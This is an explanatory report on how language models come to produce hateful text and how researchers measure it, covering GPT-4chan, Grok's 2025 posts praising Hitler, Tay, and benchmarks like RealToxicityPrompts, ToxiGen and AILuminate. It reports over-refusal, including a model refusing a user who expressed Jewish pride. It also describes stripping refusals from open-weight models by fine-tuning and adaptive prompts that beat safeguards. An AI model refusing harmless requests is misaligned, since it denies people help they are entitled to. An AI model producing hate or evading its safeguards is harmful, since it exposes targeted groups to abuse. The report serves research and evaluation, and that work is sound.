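# Language models trained or deployed to produce hateful text, and the people it reaches

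## What counts as hateful output, and how a model comes to produce it

A language model is a computer program that, given some words, produces words likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on language models, and most developers train theirs to refuse requests for hateful text. But some people have trained a model on hateful posts, instructed one to write in a bigoted voice, or released one knowing it would produce hateful text. In other cases, a company has released a chatbot without the precautions that would have kept it civil.

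Research on models that produce hateful text comes from computer science, law and the study of online life, and these fields use different terms. Computer scientists measure "toxicity", while regulators worry about "hate speech". Toxicity, hate speech and harm to a person are separate things, though a newspaper reader may take either of the first two terms to mean that somebody was hurt.

### Hate speech, toxicity and implicit hate speech

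Hate speech attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex, sexuality or disability. International human rights law has no universal definition of it, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN uses its own broad definition, which covers images, memes and gestures as well as words, but excludes attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. Under that definition, a model produces hate speech when it demeans believers for their religion, but not when it only mocks their doctrine.

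Much hate speech in this sense is legal in many places. The Council of Europe's *Combating hate speech* (2022), a recommendation to member states, assigns some of it to criminal law and some to civil or administrative law. For offensive expression too mild for any legal restriction, it recommends that governments use other means, such as education and counter-speech.

Researchers who label data need a test they can apply to each sentence, and they have not agreed on one either. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from academic papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them down into 14 recurring elements. Four are core: a form of communication, a target, problematic content, and an inherent or perceived attribute of the target that motivates the attack. Without the attribute, the text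 is offensive language rather than hate speech. When Melis and colleagues had three language models classify the same texts using different definitions, the definition affected performance, though not in the same way for every model.

Toxicity is a wider and vaguer category than hate speech, covering any rude, disrespectful or abusive language. Researchers usually report it as a score from 0 to 1 from a classifier, a program that sorts or grades text. The standard classifier has long been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that closes on 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment partly as one likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such a score as a measure of hate speech, which many papers do without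 comment.

Implicit hate speech conveys a hateful meaning without slurs or swearing, through stereotype, insinuation or coded terms. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) sorts it into six kinds, including irony, white grievance and claims of inferiority, using tweets from prominent American hate groups and their followers. Only 3.2% of the hateful posts in its dataset contain swear words, compared with about 20% or more in all but one of the comparable public datasets. The figure is low partly because the researchers had already filtered out tweets containing known slurs and swear words, so it can't be used to estimate how much real-world hate is polite. Still, the dataset shows that thousands of hateful posts can contain almost nothing for a keyword filter to catch.

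Calling a film garbage and saying that only an idiot would sit through it is toxic, and a classifier may well give the remark a high toxicity score. But it is not hate speech, because it does not attack anyone for a protected characteristic.

A polite, encyclopedic sentence claiming that one ethnic group is by nature less intelligent than another is hate speech. ElSherief and colleagues would class it as "inferiority language", one of their six kinds of implicit hate, though "implicit" is a slightly awkward label for a claim made openly. A person may find the sentence deeply disrespectful, and so toxic in the ordinary sense, while a classifier gives it a low score because no single word in it is rude. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate.

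Classifiers can also make the opposite mistake with reclaimed slurs. Members of a group sometimes take a word that outsiders used against them and use it among themselves, for camaraderie or as a mark of pride. A classifier that has learned to associate the word with abuse will flag it, although the speaker demeans nobody. Reclaimed uses can be hard to tell from abusive ones, even for members of the group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities label posts containing one of three slurs, with 100 posts per slur. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the LGBTQIA+ annotators scored 0.15, the Black annotators 0.06 and the women 0.21. The groups were small and recruited through AI research networks, so the results can't be generalized to whole communities, but they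 do show that members of the same group can disagree about what a post means.

Current AI moderation does not settle the question either. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran eight systems based on language models over the same 300 posts. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots, not free-standing posts. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their verdicts. The annotators judged whether a use was reclaimed on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, so it is unclear how to judge a slur in a chatbot's own reply, since a language model belongs to no such group.

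### How a model comes to write what it writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In symbols, a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a text of $n$ tokens the probability

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

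The parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The tokens to the right of the bar are the context, which is all the input the model has when it produces the next token. Apart from chance in picking each token, the output depends only on the parameters and the context. Hateful output must therefore result from one or both of these, and it reaches the reader only if no check between the model and the reader stops it.

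Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and billions or trillions of examples. Developers often filter the data to reduce harmful content, but internet text contains a great deal of abuse, and some gets through. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so if it is given the opening of a racist rant, it will most likely continue the rant.

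Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text. It makes the model more likely to produce similar text, and it works the same way whether that text is medical notes or racist posts. Post-training is the stage at which developers make a base model follow instructions and avoid unwanted output. They fine-tune it on good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters again with rewards for the answers people prefer and penalties for the rest. A chatbot's refusals come mostly from post-training. This stage makes hateful answers less likely, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

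A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a deployed model places at the start of every conversation. It adds context without changing the model's parameters. An operator can rewrite it in minutes and alter the tone of every reply that follows, but the results can be unexpected. An expert quoted in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) cautioned that models do not "precisely understand" their system prompts and are still predicting the next word.

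### Four routes to hateful output

Training a model on hateful text changes its parameters. A clear example is GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher made by fine-tuning an existing model on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, known for racism and antisemitism. *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (Kurenkov, 2022), an essay in The Gradient, explains that the training optimized the model to mimic the board's users. A model trained this way is likely to continue even an ordinary prompt with hateful text, without being asked for it.

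Instructions in the context can make a model produce hateful text without changing its parameters. They can come from the operator, in the system prompt, or from a user who asks for a bigoted speech or character. The same model can therefore be civil on one website and hateful on another. An instruction can have this effect without mentioning any group. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X in July 2025. xAI blamed this largely on lines about candour and tone in Grok's instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

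Hateful material already in the conversation can also lead a model to produce hateful text, even without an instruction, because a model continues the text it is given. The material may come from the user's earlier messages or from posts that the software has fetched and added to the context, written by people who may never have addressed the chatbot. Both an instruction and earlier material contributed in Grok's case. xAI found that an instruction to follow the tone of a post had led the bot to reinforce hate speech from earlier in the same thread.

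Another route is a lack of safeguards, which someone can remove or never install. An operator can deploy a base model that has had no post-training, or run a chatbot without the separate filter that many companies use to block harmful inputs and outputs. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, a user can fine-tune the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the safeguards of such models as easier to remove, and adds that nobody can recall the models after release. Missing safeguards leave the other three routes unchecked, but they supply no hateful content themselves. A base model asked about gardening, for example, will mostly produce text about gardening.

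The remedy depends on how the model came to produce hateful text. An operator can delete a bad system prompt the same day, but copies of a model trained on hateful text stay on the computers of everyone who downloaded it.

### What "deliberate" covers

People mean different things when they call a hateful model deliberate. Someone may want hateful text in circulation and build or instruct a model to produce it. Someone else may want attention, a joke or a dataset, and know that hateful text will result. A company may neither want nor expect hateful text, though with ordinary care it would have foreseen it. This last case is negligence, and the only deliberate act in it is the decision to deploy the model.

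Four well-known chatbots and models fall at different points on this scale. Arya, from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, is closest to intent because Gab wrote doubt about the Holocaust into its system prompt. GPT-4chan is in the middle. Kilcher called the project a "prank", but he warned in the documentation published with the model that hate speech was very likely. Grok's hateful posts of July 2025 fall between GPT-4chan and negligence. xAI said an update had mistakenly restored outdated instructions, but someone had originally written those instructions to make the bot willing to offend. Tay is a case of negligence. Microsoft put it on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had drawn racist posts out of it.

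Researchers also generate hateful text on purpose, usually to train programs that detect it. Kurenkov, in The Gradient, lists four such projects and points out that none of them released a model trained to generate hate speech. One of the four, ToxiGen, openly discussed how its method could be misused and required people to fill in a form before they could obtain the data. Its researchers foresaw hateful output as clearly as Kilcher did, but they took more care over who could obtain it.

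The Council of Europe lists "the intent of the speaker" among the factors that decide how severe a piece of hate speech is. When a model writes the words, a developer, an operator and a user have each contributed, and their intentions may differ. For example, an operator who wants propaganda can use a model built by a careful developer.

### Capability, exposure and harm

None of this establishes that anyone read the output or was harmed by it. Capability is what a model can produce. Researchers test it by giving a model many prompts and grading its responses. The results depend heavily on the prompts, and a model that writes abuse only after an hour of attempts to elicit it differs from one that writes it in reply to a greeting.

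Exposure is the hateful text people see, measured through view counts, platform records, and surveys that ask people what they have come across. A model's ability to produce such text is a poor guide to exposure. A model that produces it readily exposes almost nobody if it stays on one researcher's computer, while a chatbot that produces it rarely can reach a great many people if it posts on a large social network. Output counts are also easily mistaken for exposure. GPT-4chan's bots wrote more than 30,000 posts, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read them.

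Harm means the effects on people, including fear, humiliation, withdrawal from public debate, worse treatment by others, and violence. To show it, researchers need to compare people who encountered the material with similar people who did not, carefully reconstruct particular incidents, or gather testimony from those affected. Testimony can establish that a person suffered, but it is weak evidence of how common the suffering is. A lack of documented harm is also weak evidence that no harm occurred if nobody has looked for it.

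Hateful text can also harm the targeted group, meaning the people it attacks, without any of them reading it. If a landlord reads the text and then turns away a tenant from that group, counting how many members of the group saw it does not measure this harm.

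## How toxicity in generated text is measured

The standard procedure for measuring toxicity in generated text dates from 2020 and suits base models, which continue whatever text they are given. Chatbots need other tests because they refuse many requests, and a polite refusal gets a low toxicity score whether or not refusing was appropriate.

### The standard procedure

The procedure has four steps.

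1. Researchers choose a set of prompts, usually the openings of sentences, and sort them into toxic and non-toxic with a classifier.
2. The model writes several continuations of each prompt, typically 25. They differ because the software picks each token partly by chance.
3. A classifier, usually Perspective API, gives every continuation a score from 0 to 1.
4. The researchers combine the scores into one or two figures for the whole set.

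The two usual figures both depend on the worst continuation of each prompt. Let $N$ be the number of prompts, $k$ the number of continuations per prompt, and $s_{ij}$ the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over the prompts:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k}s_{ij}.$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more:

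$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model writes three continuations of each of two prompts. The toxicity scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the first prompt, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of the two highest scores, 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5. Toxicity probability is also 0.5, because one of the two prompts has a continuation above the threshold. But only one of the six continuations, or about 17%, is above it.

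"Expected maximum toxicity" is based on Perspective scores, which Perspective's developers calibrated so that users can read them as the probability that a text is toxic. Strictly, then, the metric doesn't measure how vicious the worst text is. A remark that scores 0.9 is more likely to count as toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it may be no crueller.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *RealToxicityPrompts*, along with a dataset of the same name containing about 100,000 prompts. They took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective API. Because toxic sentences are fairly rare online, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. Roughly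 22,000 prompts scored as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic.

This design affects what "non-toxic prompt" means. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, because the abuse in a sentence was usually in only one half of it. So more than a third of the non-toxic prompts are harmless openings of sentences that the classifier rated toxic as a whole. The non-toxic prompts are real web text, but they lead into abuse far more often than the openings of random web sentences would.

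Gehman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Salesforce's CTRL. CTRL takes a code that sets what kind of text it imitates, so they tested it once with the code for web text and once with the code for Wikipedia. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
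| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Every model produced toxic text when given toxic prompts, as expected of base models. The paper's best-known result, shown in the last column, is that each model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for about half of the non-toxic prompts. Model size made little difference. GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested, yet the two scored almost the same.

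The models also produced toxic text when given only a start-of-text marker. GPT-2's toxicity probability over 25 such generations was 0.33, and the expected maximum toxicity of all five models passed 0.5 within 100 generations. CTRL in its Wikipedia mode was much less toxic than the others without a prompt, but it lost most of that advantage when given one, so a few words of context can outweigh an instruction to a base model to write like an encyclopedia.

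For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, but others were innocuous and ended just after an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase. The classifier's errors affect all these figures, since its labels matched the researchers' on only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's text.

### What a toxicity probability of 0.48 means

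GPT-2's 0.48 means that for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, at least one of 25 continuations reached the threshold. The share of all continuations that reached it can be much lower.

To get from there to a rate for single continuations, suppose that every continuation of every prompt has the same chance $p$ of being toxic, and that the draws are independent. The chance that all 25 continuations of a prompt stay below the threshold is then $(1-p)^{25}$, so

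$$\text{toxicity probability}=1-(1-p)^{25}.$$

Setting this to 0.48 gives $(1-p)^{25}=0.52$, and so

$$p=1-0.52^{1/25}\approx 0.026.$$

On these assumptions, about 2.6% of GPT-2's individual continuations are toxic. The same calculation for toxic prompts, where the toxicity probability is 0.88, gives about 8.1%.

It is fair to assume that continuations are independent, because the software samples each one afresh from the same prompt. However, prompts do not all share one rate, since some are far more provocative than others, and assuming that they do makes the estimate too low. A prompt with a 10% rate already has a 93% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25, so raising its rate further barely changes toxicity probability but does raise the average number of toxic continuations.

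For example, suppose half of the prompts have a rate of 10% and the other half a rate of 0.13%. Toxicity probability is again 0.48, but the average rate is about 5%, nearly double the estimate. In the most extreme case, 48% of the prompts always produce toxic text and the rest never do, so the average rate is 48%. In general, if $p_i$ is the rate for prompt $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average rate,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{25}\right]\le 1-(1-\bar p)^{25},$$

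because the curve $1-(1-p)^{25}$ flattens as $p$ rises. The 2.6% is therefore a minimum.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) measured the rate directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They had the same small version of GPT-2 write one continuation for each prompt in part of RealToxicityPrompts, and 4.2% of the continuations scored 0.5 or more. This fits the argument only loosely, because the paper doesn't give the size of the subset and describes its prompts as non-toxic in one place and as a mixture in another. For a mixture in the dataset's own proportions, the minimum would be about 3.8% instead of 2.6%, and the measured rate is above both.

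A company whose chatbot sends a million replies a day needs the rate per message, since 2.6% would mean 26,000 toxic replies. A company worried about a user who presses "regenerate" until a toxic reply appears needs a figure for the worst of many attempts. That second figure grows with the number of attempts even though the model stays the same, so a toxicity probability means almost nothing without the number of samples. If each attempt has a 2.6% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 48% in 25 attempts and about 93% in 100.

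### How much the settings matter

The result depends on temperature as well as the number of samples. Temperature controls how randomly each token is picked. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, so repeated continuations are nearly identical. At 1.0, it samples according to the model's own probabilities, so unlikely continuations appear more often.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested base models on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, a larger version of GPT-2 produced toxic text for 63.9% of the prompts. With 25 continuations at a temperature of 1.0, it did so for 99.1%. For Qwen3-4B, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figures were 29.5% and 63.7%. The number of continuations and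 the temperature changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The newer model's rate under the harsher conditions is about the same as GPT-2's under the gentler ones, so comparing those two figures across papers could wrongly suggest that models had not improved since GPT-2.

The choice of prompts matters even more. At the low temperature, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced toxic text for 61.7% of the provocative prompts, 10.1% of the adversarial questions in AttaQ, and 0.3% of the Wikipedia sentence openings in BOLD.

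In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (January 2026), Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu gave seven open-weight models prompts from DecodingTrust, a 2023 collection of tests, and scored the output with Perspective API. On toxic prompts, three of the models had toxicity probabilities above 98%.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
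| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Bloom 7B | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as mirroring their prompts, with insults leading to more insults and obscenity to more obscenity. But the three models above 98% are base models from 2023 and 2024. The post-trained "Instruct" versions did better on both kinds of prompt, though 63% and 79% are still high.

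The paper defines toxicity probability as the average toxicity score, expressed as a percentage. That can't be right, because the figure for Llama 3.1 8B is above 84%, while its expected maximum toxicity on the same prompts was 0.84, and an average score can't be higher than the average of the highest scores. The percentages look more like the usual measure, which is the share of prompts that lead to text scoring above a threshold. The ranking of the models is probably sound, but the percentages don't belong in a table next to those from 2020.

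### ToxiGen and implicit hate

RealToxicityPrompts tests mainly for open abuse, because both the choice of prompts and the scoring rely on a classifier that tends to miss implicit hate. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) provides a dataset to address implicit hate, with 274,186 short statements about 13 groups. Of the statements, 98.2% have no slurs or swear words. The groups are Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities.

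GPT-3 wrote the statements, imitating examples that the researchers had collected. For every group, about half the statements are toxic and half are benign. This balance is meant to keep a classifier from learning to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse, which can happen when most mentions in its training data are toxic. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts.

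Each statement's label comes from the kind of examples GPT-3 was imitating, not from a person who read the result, so human annotators checked a sample. They called 94.5% of the toxic examples hate speech, which suggests the labels are good but not perfect. They also took about 90% of the machine-written statements for human writing, so a model from 2020 could already write prejudice that passed as a person's.

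Hartvigsen and colleagues meant ToxiGen mainly for training and testing classifiers. They found that further training on it improved classifiers' results on three sets of human-written posts by 7 to 19%. Other researchers now use it to test models that generate text. *Do You CARE to Generalize* (2026), for example, has a model complete a sentence that begins with the name of a group, then uses another language model, rather than Perspective API, to label the completion as toxic or not.

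### Counting refusals

Chatbots typically decline requests for hateful text, so many tests of current systems report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the system declines. This rate is a poor guide on its own, because a system that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100%.

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both ways of going wrong in 21 open-weight chat models. They sorted each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and calculated two rates:

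$$\text{over-refusal}=P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{benign prompt}),$$
$$\text{harmful compliance}=P(\text{unsafe reply}\mid\text{toxic prompt}).$$

Across the 21 models, the rate of over-refusal was almost uncorrelated with the rate of harmful compliance (−0.032), so more cautious models were not consistently safer. The table shows results for four of the models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that covers hate and nine other kinds of harm.

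| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless requests but still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, so a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests without making it refuse many harmless ones.

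Hasan and Biswas also used ToxiGen's statements as prompts. Harmful compliance was much rarer with these prompts. All but five models gave unsafe replies to at most 0.22% of the toxic prompts, and the highest rate was Airavata's 4.22%. Over-refusal was common, at 17% for Llama 3 8B. That model refused to answer one user who expressed pride in being Jewish, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory. A crude test would count this refusal as caution, even though it shows the user that the chatbot treats their identity as a hazard.

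The paper's figures only weakly support its main finding about groups, that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata gave unsafe replies to 8.99% of the toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model, but it is the only model that clearly did worst on that group. DeepSeek-R1 7B did worst on prompts about Jewish people, giving unsafe replies to 0.59% of them, compared with 0.05% of those about mental disability.

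Refusing can be a mistake even when the prompt contains hate. Moderators and researchers sometimes ask a model to rewrite a hateful post in civil language. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused such requests between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Refusal rates were highest for the dataset with the most names of social groups.

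### Guard models and model judges

People are best at judging whether a reply is a refusal or hateful, but Hasan and Biswas had more than seven million replies to sort. Two kinds of program, guard models and model judges, now do most of this sorting. A guard model is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Companies also run guard models as live filters between a chatbot and its users. A model judge is a general-purpose language model given grading instructions in its prompt.

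Both have an advantage over a toxicity classifier because they can consider the request as well as the reply. A judge can recognise a reply that opens with a disclaimer and then does what the user wanted. It can also apply whatever definition of hate speech the researchers give it, whereas Perspective API offers a fixed set of scores, including one for identity attacks. Perspective is about to close, so researchers are likely to rely on such models even more.

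Language models used as judges disagree most about harmful compliance. Hasan and Biswas had two models judge every reply, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The rates the two judges gave the tested models correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Most of the disputed replies contained partial disclaimers or indirect help, so whether the model had complied was a matter of judgement.

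Hasan and Biswas tried to find out which judge was right. One of them read 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reports agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those numbers can't both be correct, because agreeing with one judge on these replies means disagreeing with the other, so it is still unclear which judge was right. When a model's rate of hateful output is a fraction of a percent, the measured rate can easily depend more on which judge is used than on which model is tested.

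*PowerBench* (2026) uses a better check. It tests how models respond to requests that would shift power from some people to others, not hate speech, but grading refusals poses the same problem. Five people labelled a sample of 60 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model had written each reply. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. That standard is sensible but not high for hate speech, because human annotators often disagree sharply about it.

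### The hate category in AILuminate

The most developed public test of this kind is AILuminate, from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities that makes AI benchmarks. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the first full version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including hate, violent crime and bad financial advice.

A reply fails the hate test if it demeans or dehumanises people on the basis of "their sensitive, personal characteristics". Replies that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal record pass, as do hateful lines spoken by characters in a story and accounts of historical hatred that treat the victims with respect. Incitement to hate-motivated violence falls under violent crime instead. This standard is close to the definition of hate speech but far from that of toxicity, because a reply full of abuse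 about politicians would pass.

The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train their systems on them. Some imitate a user who asks for hateful text outright. Others imitate one who knows a little about safeguards and offers an excuse, such as claiming to be a researcher. Each exchange consists of one prompt and one reply.

Several guard models and general language models then judge the replies by a combined vote. MLCommons fine-tuned some of these models on replies that three human raters had labelled, and it doesn't disclose exactly which models it uses or how it combines their votes. It designed the process to miss as few bad replies as possible, accepting many false alarms in return. Ghosh and colleagues call these errors the largest known source of uncertainty in the results, and warn that the margin of error for one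 system can span more than one grade.

The grade depends on the percentage of replies that break the rules, $S$, and on how it compares with the percentage for a reference system:

$$S=\frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\times 100\%,\qquad S^{*}=\frac{S}{S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The reference comes from the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores.

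| Grade | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | $S$ of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | $S^{*}$ of 0.5 or less |
| Good | $S^{*}$ between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^{*}$ from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | $S^{*}$ of 3 or more |

Every grade except the top one, "Excellent", is therefore relative to the reference. "Very Good" means at most half as many violations as the reference, however many the reference has. "Excellent" has a fixed and very strict limit. With 1,000 prompts about hate, it allows only one violation in that category, so a faultless system could miss the grade if the jury wrongly flagged a couple of its responses.

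Violations are graded by the topic of the prompt, not the content of the reply, so a racist answer to a prompt about violent crime counts against the system's grade for violent crime rather than hate. The prompts also follow American norms, although hateful language varies a good deal from country to country. As an experiment, MLCommons had Tattle, an Indian organisation, write 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists.

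### Results for frontier models

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but all the models tested did worse when prompts were designed to get around their safeguards. The size of the drop depends on the attacker's effort. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a program that adapted its prompts to the target raised its success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A fixed list of prompts, however long, is therefore a poor measure of how well a system resists a determined user.

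Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, runs a smaller comparison called the *Responsible AI Bench*. It uses 50 adversarial prompts, some from web forums in Singlish, the local form of English, and places them in four settings where a local organisation might use a chatbot. The models refused 88% of the time on average. The other 12% of replies aren't all hateful, because a model can answer a hostile prompt harmlessly and the prompts also cover insults, sexual content, self-harm, violence and misconduct.

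Neither source separates hate from other hazards, so neither gives the rate at which a frontier model writes hate speech. They do support the broader conclusion that the leading chatbots seldom produce harmful text when simply asked for it, but do so more often when someone tries hard to elicit it. The 98% figures for older base models come from a different kind of test on a different kind of system, so they don't represent the state of AI in 2026.

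## Where toxicity scores go wrong

Many papers draw conclusions about hate from the toxicity scores of the Perspective classifier. This is sound only if toxicity has a clear definition, a classifier can recognise it in isolated text, and a score means the same thing from year to year and for every group and language. Hartmann and colleagues dispute all three assumptions in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the classifier. Of these papers, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, and 18 critiqued it. The other 140 relied on its scores: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Any error in those scores carries over into the papers' results.

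### What the score claims to measure

Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, but not all readers react that way. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds led them to spend less time there, so the posts had been keeping some of them on the site. An insult can drive away its target and entertain other readers, and a single score for the text can't describe both effects.

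The training labels don't quite match the published definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

The mismatch between toxicity and hate speech is more serious. Some researchers use Perspective's separate "identity attack" score as a stand-in for hate speech and acknowledge that the two differ. Others use the general toxicity score without comment to measure hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. One study cited by Hartmann and colleagues compared Perspective with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best cut-off, Perspective's F1 score was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil posts that are flagged, and a perfect classifier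 scores 1.

There is also a catch in reading a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, and few real collections look like that. Let $s$ be the score and $\pi$ the share of toxic texts in some other collection. If the score is accurate on the balanced dataset, and the toxic and non-toxic texts in the collection resemble those in the dataset, then Bayes' rule gives

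$$P(\text{toxic}\mid s)=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

If 5% of the texts in a collection are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has about a 32% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5 has only a 5% chance. Counting every text above 0.5 as toxic will therefore produce many false alarms in a mostly civil collection.

Researchers don't agree on the cut-off, so a post that scores 0.4 can count as toxic in one paper but not in another. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 for RealToxicityPrompts, and other papers use 0.7. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a study of Hindi social media posts, counts anything above 0.2 as toxic, after checking that choice against other methods.

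### Text without context

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. The limit doesn't affect the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but abuse at the end of a long chatbot reply would not change the score.

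Toxicity scores fail most clearly on implicit hate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries run in 2024. On the ToxiGen dataset, where the hate is mostly implicit, Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the benign ones. Because half of the statements in the test were toxic, about 43% of those it didn't flag were hateful, so a low score is weak evidence that a text is free of hate.

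Part of the problem is the cut-off score. Perspective would rate a toxic statement from ToxiGen higher than a benign one about 83% of the time, so its scores partly reflected implicit hate, but most of the hateful statements still fell below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them but also flagged more benign statements.

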